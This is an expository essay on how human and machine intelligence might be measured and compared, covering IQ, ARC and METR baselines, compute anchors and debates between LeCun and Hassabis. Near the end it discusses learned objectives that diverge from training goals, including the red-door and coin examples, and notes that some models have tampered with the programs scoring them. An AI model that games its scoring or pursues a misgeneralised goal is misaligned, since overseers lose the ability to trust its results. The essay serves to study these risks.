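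Even an exact rate would not measure intelligence. A mathematician who spends a year working out whether a conjecture is true produces a 1-bit answer. A coin toss also counts as 1 bit, because the calculation is based on the number of possible answers, not on how hard it was to find the right one.

### How much a brain can store

Zheng and Meister also estimate how much a brain could store. The human brain has about 10¹⁴ connections between neurons, and if the strength of each one can hold about 5 bits, the total is some 50 terabytes. They regard this as far too high, because most combinations of strengths would not make a working brain. The genome and experience also supply much less information than this. The human genome contains at most 0.8 gigabytes, and someone who absorbed 10 bits every second for 100 years would add less than 4 gigabytes.

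The psychologist Thomas Landauer had reached an even lower figure in 1986. He estimated from experiments on how much people remembered of text, pictures and other material that they retained about 2 bits per second. Allowing for forgetting, this came to roughly a billion bits, or 125 megabytes, over a lifetime.

The highest of these figures is 400,000 times the lowest, but the highest is the capacity of the brain's connections and the lowest is how much people showed they had remembered. Landauer's method misses anything his tests did not cover, such as how to ride a bicycle. The connection-based estimate assumes that every distinguishable strength of a connection stores something useful. The 7.6 billion parameters of a model like Qwen2.5-7B take up about 15 gigabytes at 16 bits each, which is more than Landauer's estimate for a human lifetime and far less than the connection-based estimate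 for a brain.

### The person or the culture

Multiplying two 20-digit numbers by the school method takes 400 small multiplications and many additions. Almost nobody can do this in their head, but a patient twelve-year-old can do it on paper. The child's working memory is the same with or without paper, but paper removes the need to remember intermediate results. The method took mathematicians centuries to develop.

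Most tests measure a mixture of a person's own ability and what their culture has taught them. Average performance on IQ tests rose by about three points a decade in many countries during the twentieth century, a trend known as the Flynn effect. Genes cannot have changed that quickly, so the causes must lie in schooling, health, smaller families or other changes in how people lived. Reported scores don't show the rise because testers reset the average to 100 whenever they recalibrate. If ordinary social change can raise performance this much, the scores of any one generation are poor evidence of what human brains can do.

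Institutions extend the limit further by letting people divide up the work. *Topic Modeling* calculates that someone who read two books a week for 70 years would finish 7,280, a tiny part of any large library. A company of thousands can design every component of an airliner, which no engineer could do alone. Members of an institution still have to coordinate through speech and writing, at roughly the rates in Zheng and Meister's table.

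Some limits remain even with better tools. In *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, the blogger Towell argues that a notebook can store 500 variables but does not let anyone consider them all together. Someone who can relate only about seven at a time may never notice a pattern that involves hundreds. His example is protein folding, in which thousands of interactions jointly determine a molecule's shape. Scientists with supercomputers spent decades trying to predict these shapes before AlphaFold, a DeepMind neural network, largely succeeded. But people designed AlphaFold, so whether it passed a human limit or extended it depends on whether we count tools as part of human cognition.

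A fair comparison between people and language models therefore has to state what help each side gets. It is strange to compare a model trained on much of what people have written with an adult who has no books or internet access. A research institute with a century of records would be much harder for the model to outperform.

### Intelligence across all possible environments

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried to define intelligence without using people as the standard. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they imagine an agent that interacts with an environment and receives rewards. They score its expected total reward in each environment μ as a number V(μ) between 0 and 1, then add up its scores over all environments that a computer could simulate:

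intelligence = sum over all μ of 2^(−K(μ)) · V(μ).

K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates the environment, so simple environments count for more than complicated ones. If there were only three environments, with programs of 5, 10 and 20 bits, their weights would be 1/32, 1/1,024 and about 1/1,000,000. An agent that scored 0.6 in the simplest environment and 0 in the others would get 0.0188 overall, more than the 0.0166 for an agent that scored 0.5 in the simplest and 1 in the others. In the full sum, the much larger number of complicated environments partly makes up for their small weights.

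Legg and Hutter wanted a definition that could serve as a practical test, but nobody can calculate this sum, partly because no program can compute K(μ) for every environment. If one could, we could use it to write a short program that found the first environment with a K above a million bits and simulated it. That program might be only a few thousand bits long, yet it would simulate an environment that needs a program of more than a million bits, which is a contradiction.

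Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, call the measure "only asymptotically computable". A computer can keep improving its estimate but can never determine how close the estimate is to the true value. Legg and Veness built a prototype test and used it to compare several simple artificial agents. The weights also depend on the programming language used to measure K, so changing the language can change which of two agents scores higher.

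*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in a wide range of environments, but objects to using Occam's razor to justify the weights given to those environments, because the real world need not be among the simplest that fit what people have observed. Under Legg and Hutter's definition, Hutter's ideal agent AIXI has the highest possible intelligence, but no computer can run AIXI exactly. The definition therefore sets an upper limit for all agents without showing how far below it people are.

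### Intelligence as efficient learning

François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency over a range of tasks. The measure accounts for what the learner already knew (its priors), how much experience it had, and how different the test was from that experience. If two systems reach the same level of skill, the one that needed less prior knowledge and experience counts as more intelligent.

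The measure is roughly the difficulty of a learned skill divided by the priors and experience used to learn it. A learner that needs 10 units of priors and experience for a skill would score four times as high as one that needs 40. Unlike with IQ, it would be clear what "four times as efficient" means.

An adult who sees a new puzzle brings years of experience and whatever evolution has built into the brain, and nobody knows how many bits of that are relevant. Chollet's formal definition of intelligence also uses the lengths of shortest programs, so nobody can calculate it exactly. In practice, he tries to hold prior knowledge constant by using puzzles that need only very basic ideas, such as objects, counting and symmetry.

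He also says that general AI should be measured against human intelligence, on tasks within a human range. His measure is therefore useful for testing whether machines have caught up with people, but much less useful for finding out what lies beyond human intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts efficient learning as a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all we ordinarily mean by the word. A doctor with 30 years of experience may learn new techniques more slowly than a student and still judge a difficult case better.

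### An IQ test for machines

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, use the psychometric model directly. They define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and they divide this into ten abilities worth 10% each:

- general knowledge
- reading and writing
- mathematics
- reasoning about new problems
- working memory
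- storing long-term memories
- retrieving long-term memories
- visual processing
- auditory processing
- speed.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that developers cannot narrow this definition to whatever their system does well, because psychologists drew up the list of abilities in advance. But it finds that Hendrycks and colleagues do not say whether a system that performs only when prompted would qualify.

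Adding the scores up is more controversial. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that a system could score 90% for speed and zero for storing memories, and its speed would still add 9 points to the total. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 a total of 57% despite scoring it zero for memory storage. They also warn that a system with 90% overall and no memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend reporting all the individual scores.

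*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* proposes other kinds of average, which penalise weak areas more heavily. If two abilities score 90% and 10%, the ordinary average is 50%, the geometric mean (the square root of 90 × 10) is 30% and the harmonic mean is 18%. If either ability scored zero, the geometric and harmonic means would also be zero.

Scores on tests designed for people may also mean something different for machines. In people, abilities tend to rise and fall together, so a short vocabulary test also gives some indication of reasoning ability. GPT-5 had full marks in mathematics and none in memory storage, a combination that would be extraordinary in a healthy adult. We can therefore infer less about a machine's untested abilities from a few tests than we can about a person's.

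The human standard that Hendrycks and colleagues use, a score of 100%, represents someone who has mastered everything tested, and they explain that a college degree is not enough. Most people would score lower, so by this definition they would not quite have general intelligence.

### Who provides the human baseline?

Many AI tests compare people and machines on the same tasks, without relying on a theory of intelligence. The result depends heavily on who takes part and how the testers combine the scores.

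Chollet's first set of puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, shows how large the difference between average and best human performance can be. Two people originally tried the private puzzles and scored 97% and 98%. *H-ARC* (2024) later tested a much larger group on the public ones. On the harder public set, the average person solved 47.8% with one attempt and 64.2% with three, but 98.8% of the puzzles were solved by at least one participant. A machine that scored 80% would be well above or well below "human level", depending on whether that means the average person or the best answer anyone gave to each puzzle.

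In *ARC-AGI-2*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) tested people more systematically. They recruited 407 members of the public, who worked alone at computers for 90 minutes. Each person received $115 to $150 for taking part and $5 for every task solved. Participants succeeded in 62% of their attempts at individual test grids, including grids left out of the final benchmark.

Chollet and colleagues say that people can solve 100% of the tasks in the final version. This means that between two and ten people tried each task and at least two solved it, not that anyone solved them all. If ten people tried five tasks and a different pair solved each one, every task would count as solvable, although each person had solved only one.

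The selection of tasks also favours people. Chollet and colleagues discarded tasks that fewer than two people had solved, and *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes the aim of the series as "easy for humans, hard for AI". This is a sensible way to find out what machines still lack, but it cannot give a balanced comparison of people and machines. Someone could just as easily collect tasks that are easy for machines and hard for people, such as long division.

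For *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation tested 486 people in San Francisco on 414 candidate games and kept 135 of them. Ten people tried each game, and a game was eligible for the benchmark if at least two of them completed every level. A game that only 20% of people could complete would have a 62% chance of qualifying.

The score for ARC-AGI-3 depends on how many actions a player takes. The baseline for each level, h, is the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it. A machine that takes a actions scores (h/a)² for the level, so one that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more.

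People who failed the level do not affect the baseline. Suppose five of the ten complete it in 10, 11, 12, 15 and 24 actions, and the other five give up. The baseline is 12. The slowest finisher would get 25% under the rule used to score machines, and the five who gave up would get nothing, so the ten people would average less than 50%. The foundation also left out people who rushed through the games with little effort, which is reasonable but raises the human standard further. A machine score of 60% could therefore beat a typical visitor's, even though people "can solve 100%" of the games.

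METR's time horizons raise a different problem, because they measure a task's difficulty by how long people take to do it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 800 timed human attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. The participants were professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity with about five years of experience on average, and most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. Researchers estimated the times for 21 of the tasks because no person had attempted them.

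Kwa and colleagues estimated how long each task takes people from successful attempts only. On the longer tasks, people succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts, or 51%, so nearly half the attempts were left out. Suppose two people finish a task in one hour and four hours, and two others give up. The geometric mean of the successful times is two hours, but if the others would have needed 16 hours each, the geometric mean for all four would be nearly six. The 50% success rate that defines a model's horizon is also about the rate skilled people achieved on these longer tasks.

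Familiarity with a project matters even more than skill. On a small set of real tasks from METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. The AI systems did about as well as the contractors' times would predict. A "16-hour task" is therefore one that would take a capable newcomer 16 hours, and at those ratios an employee who knows the code might finish it in about one to three hours.

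Kevin Wei, Patricia Paskov and their colleagues reviewed 115 human baselines in 2025 and concluded that current methods were neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to support reliable comparisons between humans and AI, including claims of "superhuman" performance. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological knowledge, recommends that developers report, for human baselines, how many people took part, how they were recruited, what qualifications they had, what resources they could use and how the human and AI tests differed. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked three developers' reports from spring 2025 against the standard and found that they gave many of the recommended details inconsistently and a few not at all.

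### Are people close to an optimum?

In a post that Towell quotes, Chollet calls intelligence "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound" and compares improving it to making a ball rounder, which makes little difference once the ball is nearly a perfect sphere. On Towell's account, Chollet believes that people are already close to this bound and can get most of a machine's other advantages, such as speed and perfect recall, from external tools.

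Some learning problems do have a bound of this kind. Finding a number between 1 and a million with yes-or-no questions takes about 20 questions, because each answer can at best halve the possibilities. Someone who needs 24 is already close to the bound, and no future intelligence could do much better than 20.

However, the bound depends on what the questioner knows. If people usually choose their birth year, someone who knows this will need far fewer than 20 questions on average. The no-free-lunch theorem shows that no single set of expectations is best for every problem. Towell therefore argues that people are close to optimal only for the kinds of problem their ancestors faced. To show that people are near a general optimum, Chollet would need the value of the bound and a human score on the same scale, and neither exists.

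AlphaFold is less of a counterexample than Towell suggests, because it learned from more than 100,000 known protein structures. It was not an especially efficient learner in Chollet's sense, but it could do something people could not. Even if human learning is close to the most efficient possible, a less efficient learner with more data and a larger memory may be far more capable than people.

The opposite view is that evolution has left human intelligence well below what is possible. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that people are probably the least intelligent species that could have started a technological civilisation, because we started one as soon as we were able to. This is plausible, but the argument is about timing and doesn't show how much more intelligent a species could be.

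Zheng and Meister suggest that people manage with 10 bits per second because our ancestors lived where threats and opportunities changed slowly enough. Even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one after another, although a player who could examine thousands at once would have a huge advantage. Zheng and Meister suspect that we think about one thing at a time because the brain first evolved to steer a body, which can go in only one direction at a time.

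The body may also determine how fast the brain works. Jiang cites work showing that mammals' brains grew several thousandfold in volume during evolution while their electrical rhythms kept similar frequencies. One proposed explanation is that all mammals' muscles contract using much the same proteins, so commands have to reach the muscles within similar periods. If that is right, part of the limit on human thought comes from muscles, and a mind without them might not share it.

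Differences between people are also evidence against the idea that the typical person is near an optimum. Participants in the ARC-AGI-2 tests varied considerably in speed and accuracy, and faster people generally solved more of the tasks they tried. Their jobs, technical experience and mathematical background did not clearly explain the differences. If only the best performers are near the optimum, as Chollet could reply, then most people have noticeable room for improvement.

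His own benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, could not settle the question because it gives no extra credit for being more than 15% more efficient than the human baseline on a level. The cap is meant to stop a lucky shortcut from distorting the result, but it also means that a system that learned every game in half as many actions as people would score no higher than one that was 15% more efficient than they were.

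## What would follow if human intelligence were optimisation?

Suppose that human intelligence does come from optimisation, whether through natural selection, learning from errors or both. This would give defenders of machine learning a short argument:

1. People have general intelligence.
2. Optimisation produced human intelligence.
3. Therefore optimisation can produce general intelligence.

This kind of argument, which mathematicians call an existence proof, shows that something is possible by pointing to an example, as birds showed that things heavier than air could fly. If the premises are true, nobody can dismiss machine learning merely because it is optimisation.

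Some defenders stretch the argument into a prediction by adding another premise:

4. Gradient descent on today's objectives is optimisation.
5. Therefore gradient descent on today's objectives will produce general intelligence.

Even if human intelligence were optimisation, it wouldn't follow that gradient-based machine learning can reach general intelligence. Fitting a straight line by least squares is also optimisation, but it will never produce a system that can hold a conversation. Someone can also accept that machines could reach general intelligence without claiming that current systems are close to it. Demis Hassabis, who thinks AGI could arrive within a few years, said in January 2026 that today's systems were "nowhere near" it (Fortune, 2026).

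A critic can resist the existence proof by narrowing "optimisation" to mean optimising a fixed objective, and claiming only that this cannot produce general intelligence. Evolution is not a counterexample to that claim, because natural selection has no fixed objective: fitness depends on what other organisms do. But the critic then has to explain why a fixed objective matters so much. The claim also would not apply to some existing machine learning, such as programs that learn a game by playing against improving copies of themselves.

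In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) argues that the brain is a machine, that we will eventually be able to emulate it, and that the emulation would amount to human-level AI. His argument doesn't depend on whether human intelligence is optimisation. It supports the possibility of intelligent machines, but it gives no reason to think that training is a good way to build them.

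### Does evolution's success show that the problem is easy?

Chalmers also argues that because evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it too, and much faster. He expects this "before long", meaning within centuries. He accepts that someone could resist the argument by claiming that evolution needed enormous luck, or a history too complicated to repeat.

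It is hard to rule out that human intelligence evolved by luck. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, compare two possibilities. In one, a smooth path of small improvements leads from simple nervous systems to human intelligence, and most planets with life eventually produce it. In the other, only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life does. In both cases, any species intelligent enough to ask how it evolved will find that evolution succeeded on its own planet. Our existence is therefore much weaker evidence that intelligence evolves easily than the same success on a randomly chosen planet would be.

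How much weaker depends on an unsettled problem in probability. Some philosophers think we should favour theories on which more observers exist. This supports the view that intelligence evolves easily, but almost regardless of the biological evidence, which Shulman and Bostrom say some people may find objectionable. On the main alternatives, the details of evolutionary history matter. Octopuses and crows, for instance, evolved problem-solving separately from apes, and we could have existed without them. They are evidence that the early steps towards human intelligence are not extraordinarily difficult, although neither took the later ones. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the evidence rules out many particular ways in which intelligence could be hard to evolve, but not the general idea that it is extremely hard.

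These points weaken any argument that general intelligence can't be very difficult to produce, since evolution produced it. They don't affect the existence proof, which requires only one success.

### Search space, objective and data

Evolution and gradient descent also search over different things. Evolution varied bodies, senses, the wiring of brains and the rules by which brains learn, while gradient descent adjusts the numbers in a network that engineers have already designed. If general intelligence needs something that the design cannot express, adjusting the numbers won't provide it. Engineers do change the designs, but mostly by trial and error outside the training run.

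The abilities that optimisation produces also depend on its objective. Survival among predators, rivals and relatives rewarded many abilities, including some that nobody has written about. Training a model to predict the next word rewards whatever helps it predict text, and reinforcement learning on maths problems rewards correct answers. A model may never develop an ability that hardly affects its training scores.

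Even with the same network and objective, the result can depend on the data. Zhang and colleagues' image network did well when trained on correct labels but learned nothing useful about photographs when trained on random ones. We can't infer from the analogy with people whether text, images and practice problems contain enough to produce a general reasoner. The current abilities of language models are better evidence.

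These differences don't all favour evolution. Shulman and Bostrom list several ways natural selection is a wasteful method of producing intelligence. Greater intelligence can require more energy and delay maturity, so selection often works against it. Much of selection acts on unrelated traits, such as resistance to parasites, and lethal mutations keep recurring. An engineer could avoid most of this and set a series of tests of gradually increasing difficulty. Language models also have the advantage of training on the recorded results of human thought, which evolution lacked.

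### The computing budget

Researchers have tried to estimate how much computation went into human intelligence. They measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or multiplication. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, used such estimates to forecast transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Epoch AI describes her approach as treating the brain as a "proof of concept". There is no single obvious way to count the computation that "trained" the brain, so she considered six hypotheses, including one that counts the whole of evolution and another that counts a single human lifetime.

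Her evolution estimate covers the nervous systems of all animals since the first neurons:

10¹⁶ seconds × 10²⁵ FLOP per second = 10⁴¹ FLOP.

Cotra's lifetime estimate covers only the computation one human brain does while it matures, which she takes to last until age 32. According to the French AI safety centre CeSIA, figures for the brain's speed suggest about 10²⁷ FLOP. This seems low to CeSIA, because things people build are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts. Cotra's median was about 10²⁸ FLOP, and she gave the lifetime estimate only 5% of the weight in her forecast.

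An Nvidia processor of the 2022 generation can perform up to 3.6 × 10¹⁵ low-precision operations per second, or about 10²³ in a year. At full speed, 100,000 of them would perform 10²⁸ operations in a little under a year, and data centres of that size exist. The same processors would need almost nine trillion years to perform 10⁴¹. The computation required is therefore either feasible or absurdly large, depending on whether a machine has to repeat evolution or only the process of growing up.

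The evolution estimate may not be the upper bound Cotra takes it to be. *A concern about the evolutionary anchor* objects that it leaves out the computation needed to simulate the physical world in which animals evolved. Evolution may also have needed luck to produce human-level intelligence. If it does so on only one in a thousand planets like ours, we should expect to repeat the whole process about a thousand times, which would take 10⁴⁴ FLOP in total.

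The figure for the animals' brains is uncertain as well. Ahuja and Schmidt revised it in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* and suggested 1.79 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP, less than a fifth of Cotra's figure. That is a small change compared with the other uncertainties. Shulman and Bostrom had earlier assumed about 10²⁵ neurons in the world's animals at any time, about a tenth of them in insects. To simulate a billion years of their activity in one year, they calculated, a computer would need between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second, depending on how much detail each simulated neuron requires. (The inputs they list seem to put the lower end nearer 10³⁴.)

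They add that an engineer might save 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude by avoiding evolution's waste, and that they have no good way of telling which. A saving of 5 orders would reduce Cotra's figure to 10³⁶ FLOP, still far out of reach. A saving of 25 would reduce it to 10¹⁶, which one processor could do in about three seconds. With a range this wide, the evolution estimate rules out very little. *Forecasting Transformative AI*, a summary of Cotra's work, finds her forecast the most informative available but concedes that its many assumptions and uncertain estimates make it less reliable.

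### Comparing brains with networks

Jacob Cannell, an AI researcher, argued in 2022 that learning within a lifetime is what matters. He proposed that a brain or network's ability is roughly proportional to the computation used to train it, provided its design and learning method are flexible and efficient enough. He supported this with a table of estimates, some of which appear here.

| System | Operations during training |
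|---|---|
| Honeybee brain | 10¹⁷ |
| AlexNet, an image classifier | 5 × 10¹⁷ |
| AlphaGo | 5 × 10²⁰ |
| Cat brain | 2 × 10²¹ |
| Raven brain | 2 × 10²² |
| GPT-3 | 3 × 10²³ |
| Human brain | 10²⁵ |
| Ethereum's computers | 5 × 10²⁸ |

Cannell predicted that machines would become about as capable as people between 2026 and 2032, though he acknowledged that they might need some new algorithms. His ranking looks sensible, but comparing its middle rows requires deciding whether a program that only plays Go is more intelligent than a cat.

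The last row shows how much the model depends on its condition about design. Ethereum is a cryptocurrency whose computers used to compete at a guessing task to secure its records. By Cannell's count, they did 5,000 times as much computation as a human brain without learning anything. He included them to show that design matters. But if only "flexible and efficient" systems count, we can't use the model to tell in advance whether a new design is one of them. Developers have since trained language models with more than 10²⁵ operations, and these models still lack some abilities that every child has, such as learning continually from experience.

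The long-finned pilot whale is a further test, because its cortex has about 37 billion neurons, more than twice as many as a person's. Cannell argues that pilot whales are less intelligent than people because they mature sooner and the open ocean gives them less to learn from, with few chances to use tools. People also learn from language, which passes on what earlier generations discovered. This explanation is plausible, but it means that intelligence depends on experience and culture as well as computation.

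Cannell doubts that the human brain contains any special invention. Other mammals have the same main brain regions, and he thinks too little time has passed since our ancestors diverged from other apes for a major new design to evolve. If he is right, the search space may be less of an obstacle than critics think. A lifetime's computation might still not be enough, because a newborn brain already has a learning method that evolution took a very long time to find. The genome is small, but even short instructions can take a long search to find, just as a password of 20 random letters can take a huge number of guesses.

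### What "just" leaves out

Calling a system "just optimisation" may correctly describe how it came about, but we cannot infer from that what the system can do. A chess computer only switches transistors on and off, and no single transistor can play chess, yet the computer can beat the world champion. It is a mistake to conclude that a system cannot do something because none of its parts can. Nanda and colleagues' network only multiplies, adds and applies simple functions, but together these operations form an exact method for clock arithmetic.

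Adam Brown, a researcher at Google DeepMind, made a similar argument in a debate with Yann LeCun. He held that predicting the next token is a simple rule, but that at massive scale it produces complexity that people perceive as understanding. His argument shows that the rule's simplicity is no objection, but not that the resulting complexity will include every ability people have.

Calling a system "just optimisation" doesn't imply any particular limit until someone adds what the system optimises, over which options and with what data. "Just" is a fair criticism when the description does imply a limit. For example, a program that is just a table of memorised answers will fail on questions that are not in the table, and a model that is just a straight line can't fit a circle.

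Similarly, learning that the human brain reduces prediction errors does not show that poetry or friendship is an illusion. Calling people optimisers also does not make a spreadsheet that fits a line to sales figures any more like a person.

### Are people general?

If people are optimisers with limited time and memory, they face the limits that apply to all learners. LeCun concludes that people are specialists. In December 2025 he said on a podcast that general intelligence does not exist and that our sense of being general is "simply an illusion". The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reported the exchange that followed. LeCun used chess as an example, saying people "suck" at it because they lack the speed and memory to search many sequences of moves.

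Hassabis replied that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system must specialise to some degree, but he called the brain an approximate Turing machine, which could in theory learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. He also thought it remarkable that people had invented chess, science and the Boeing 747 using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

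Two months later, LeCun and three co-authors developed his side in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They argue that even Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best human player ever, is good at chess only compared with other people. In reply to Hassabis, they say that a brain with finite time, memory and attention can handle only a tiny share of all possible problems. In their view, people feel general because they cannot perceive their own blind spots.

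Both sides are right about different things. A person with enough time and paper can follow any procedure, but some procedures would take too long to be useful. Suppose a chess program carries out ten billion operations to choose a move. A person could do the same calculation by hand, but at one operation per second it would take more than 300 years.

Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that specialists must beat generalists, because if a system divides a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks, each task's share approaches zero. This would be convincing if tasks had nothing in common, but learning to read helps with every subject that has books, and pretraining on general text lets a language model learn many tasks with very little further training. The no-free-lunch theorem rules out a learner that is best at everything, but it allows one that is good at a large family of related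 tasks.

An origin in a narrow environment also doesn't prove that a learner is narrow. Quintin Pope, an AI alignment researcher, points out that engineers developed the transformer for language and later found that it could learn images, sound and games with few changes. Evolution could likewise have found a broadly useful way of learning while selecting for survival on the savannah. When people lose a sense, the brain can use the idle regions for other tasks, which suggests that its design is fairly flexible.

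The disagreement is partly about what "general intelligence" means. Columbia Engineering's *Meta's Yann LeCun asks how AIs will match and exceed human-level intelligence* reports that LeCun called people "highly specialized" and, in the same talk, said that human-level machine intelligence was possible. If general intelligence means the range of cognitive tasks that people can do or learn, people have it by definition, which Goldfeder and colleagues consider circular. The definition is harmless unless someone uses it to prove that people can learn anything.

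Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence". A system has it if it can learn to exceed people at anything important that people do, and can also do useful things that people can't. They would measure progress by how quickly a system learns new tasks. This avoids treating people as the standard of generality, but someone still has to decide which tasks are important.

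### Would progress stop at the human level?

If people are specialists, there is little reason to expect machines to stop improving when they reach our level. Chalmers considers whether they might stop because human intelligence is at or near the highest possible level, or at a local maximum from which no easy path leads higher. They might also stop because people can create intelligence only up to their own level. He finds neither explanation very plausible in advance. Chollet does think people are close to an optimum, but nobody has measured where that optimum is.

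Chalmers's argument depends on how people build the first human-level system. Engineers would not make a brain emulation cleverer by making it more exact, but they could probably improve a learning algorithm, run it for longer or give it more to learn from. He calls methods that can be improved in this way extendible. If gradient-based learning did reach human level, it would be strange for all these improvements to stop working at that point.

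Training on human writing doesn't have to limit a model to human ability, because predicting a text can be harder than writing it. Someone can write "56,153 = 233 × 241" after doing one multiplication. A model that reads only the first number and has to predict the rest must find its factors, which takes more work. The objective therefore keeps rewarding improvement beyond the writer's ability, although training may not achieve it. Reinforcement learning with automatic checks doesn't depend on human examples.

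Machine intelligence could still stop improving much soon after it surpasses human intelligence. The idea of an intelligence explosion assumes that a more intelligent system is proportionately better at designing its successor. Chalmers gives an example in which this assumption fails. A 10% gain in intelligence leads to a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on, so intelligence levels off about 21% above its starting point.

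Despite his doubts about language models, LeCun also expects machines to "eventually surpass human intelligence in all domains where humans are intelligent" (quoted in *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*).

### Would a trained system share its training objective?

Natural selection favoured genes that spread, but people use contraception, adopt children and spend years on music. Evan Hubinger and his co-authors used this as an analogy in *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019). If training produces a network that itself searches for good options, the network's own objective may differ from the one used to train it.

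In one of their examples, an agent learns to find doors in a maze, and every door in training is red. "Go to doors" and "go to red things" earn the same reward, so the training score can't show which goal the agent has learned. In a building with blue doors and red windows, an agent with the second goal would go to the windows. Lauro Langosco and colleagues later demonstrated this kind of failure in a video game where the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When they moved the coin, the agent often ignored it and ran to the end.

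Pope thinks evolution is a poor guide to machine learning. Evolution could shape people's values only indirectly, by changing the brain's learning process and the circuits that produce reward. Each person's values then formed through experience. Our ancestors also had no concept of genetic fitness, so they could hardly have learned to value it. But gradient descent acts directly on the network that makes the decisions, and human values appear many times in a language model's training data.

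Pope applies this to ice cream, a standard example of a taste that evolution did not select for. People like it because eating it activates their reward circuits, which makes them more likely to eat it again. Someone who never received that reward would not develop the taste. He therefore advises against rewarding an AI system for bad actions, though he grants that this is hard to avoid when the reward comes from another trained model that nobody fully understands.

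Pope is right that we can't learn from the history of human desires how often training will go wrong. But his advice doesn't solve the problem of the red doors, because the agent did nothing bad in training and was rewarded only for reaching doors. The remedy is more varied data, such as some blue doors, and it works only if the designers think of the difference or the data happen to include it.

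Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that reward is not the optimisation target. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, the change in the parameters after an action is

learning rate × reward × gradient of the log-probability of that action.

Reward here determines how strongly training reinforces what the agent just did. The network doesn't have to receive the reward as an input or represent it. If some action would earn a reward of 1,000 but the agent never tries it, that reward has no effect on the parameters. So we can't assume that a system trained with rewards will seek reward, or that it will pursue what its designers meant the reward to encourage.

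Turner's argument does not rule out that a system could learn to seek reward. Some models have tampered with the programs that scored them, and if tampering raises the score during training, gradient descent will reinforce it. Finding out what a particular system pursues requires studying that system. The analogy with evolution shows that a system's aims might differ from its training objective, but not that they will, or that they would be dangerous if they did. LeCun similarly says that being intelligent and wanting to dominate are "two different things".

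### Consciousness, understanding and moral worth

The existence proof is about what a system can do. The philosopher John Searle argued that a system could behave exactly like someone who understands without understanding anything. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese but writes sensible Chinese replies by looking up the symbols in a rulebook. Chalmers avoids such objections by defining intelligence only in terms of behaviour. He argues that machines with superhuman outputs would transform the world whether or not they were conscious.

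Chalmers believes that a system would have a mind like ours if it duplicated both our behaviour and the brain's internal computational structure. Even if he is right, we can conclude little about a language model, because gradient descent might produce the same behaviour through a very different structure. Two networks that draw the same picture of a skull, for example, can differ greatly inside. Describing both the brain and a language model as optimisers does not show that they share the same internal structure.

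People would not matter any less if their intelligence turned out to be optimisation, because moral worth is separate from intelligence. A newborn baby can't play chess, but nobody thinks a chess program matters more for that reason. If moral worth depends on the capacity to suffer, we would need to know whether a machine can suffer, and we couldn't determine that from its test scores or its training method.
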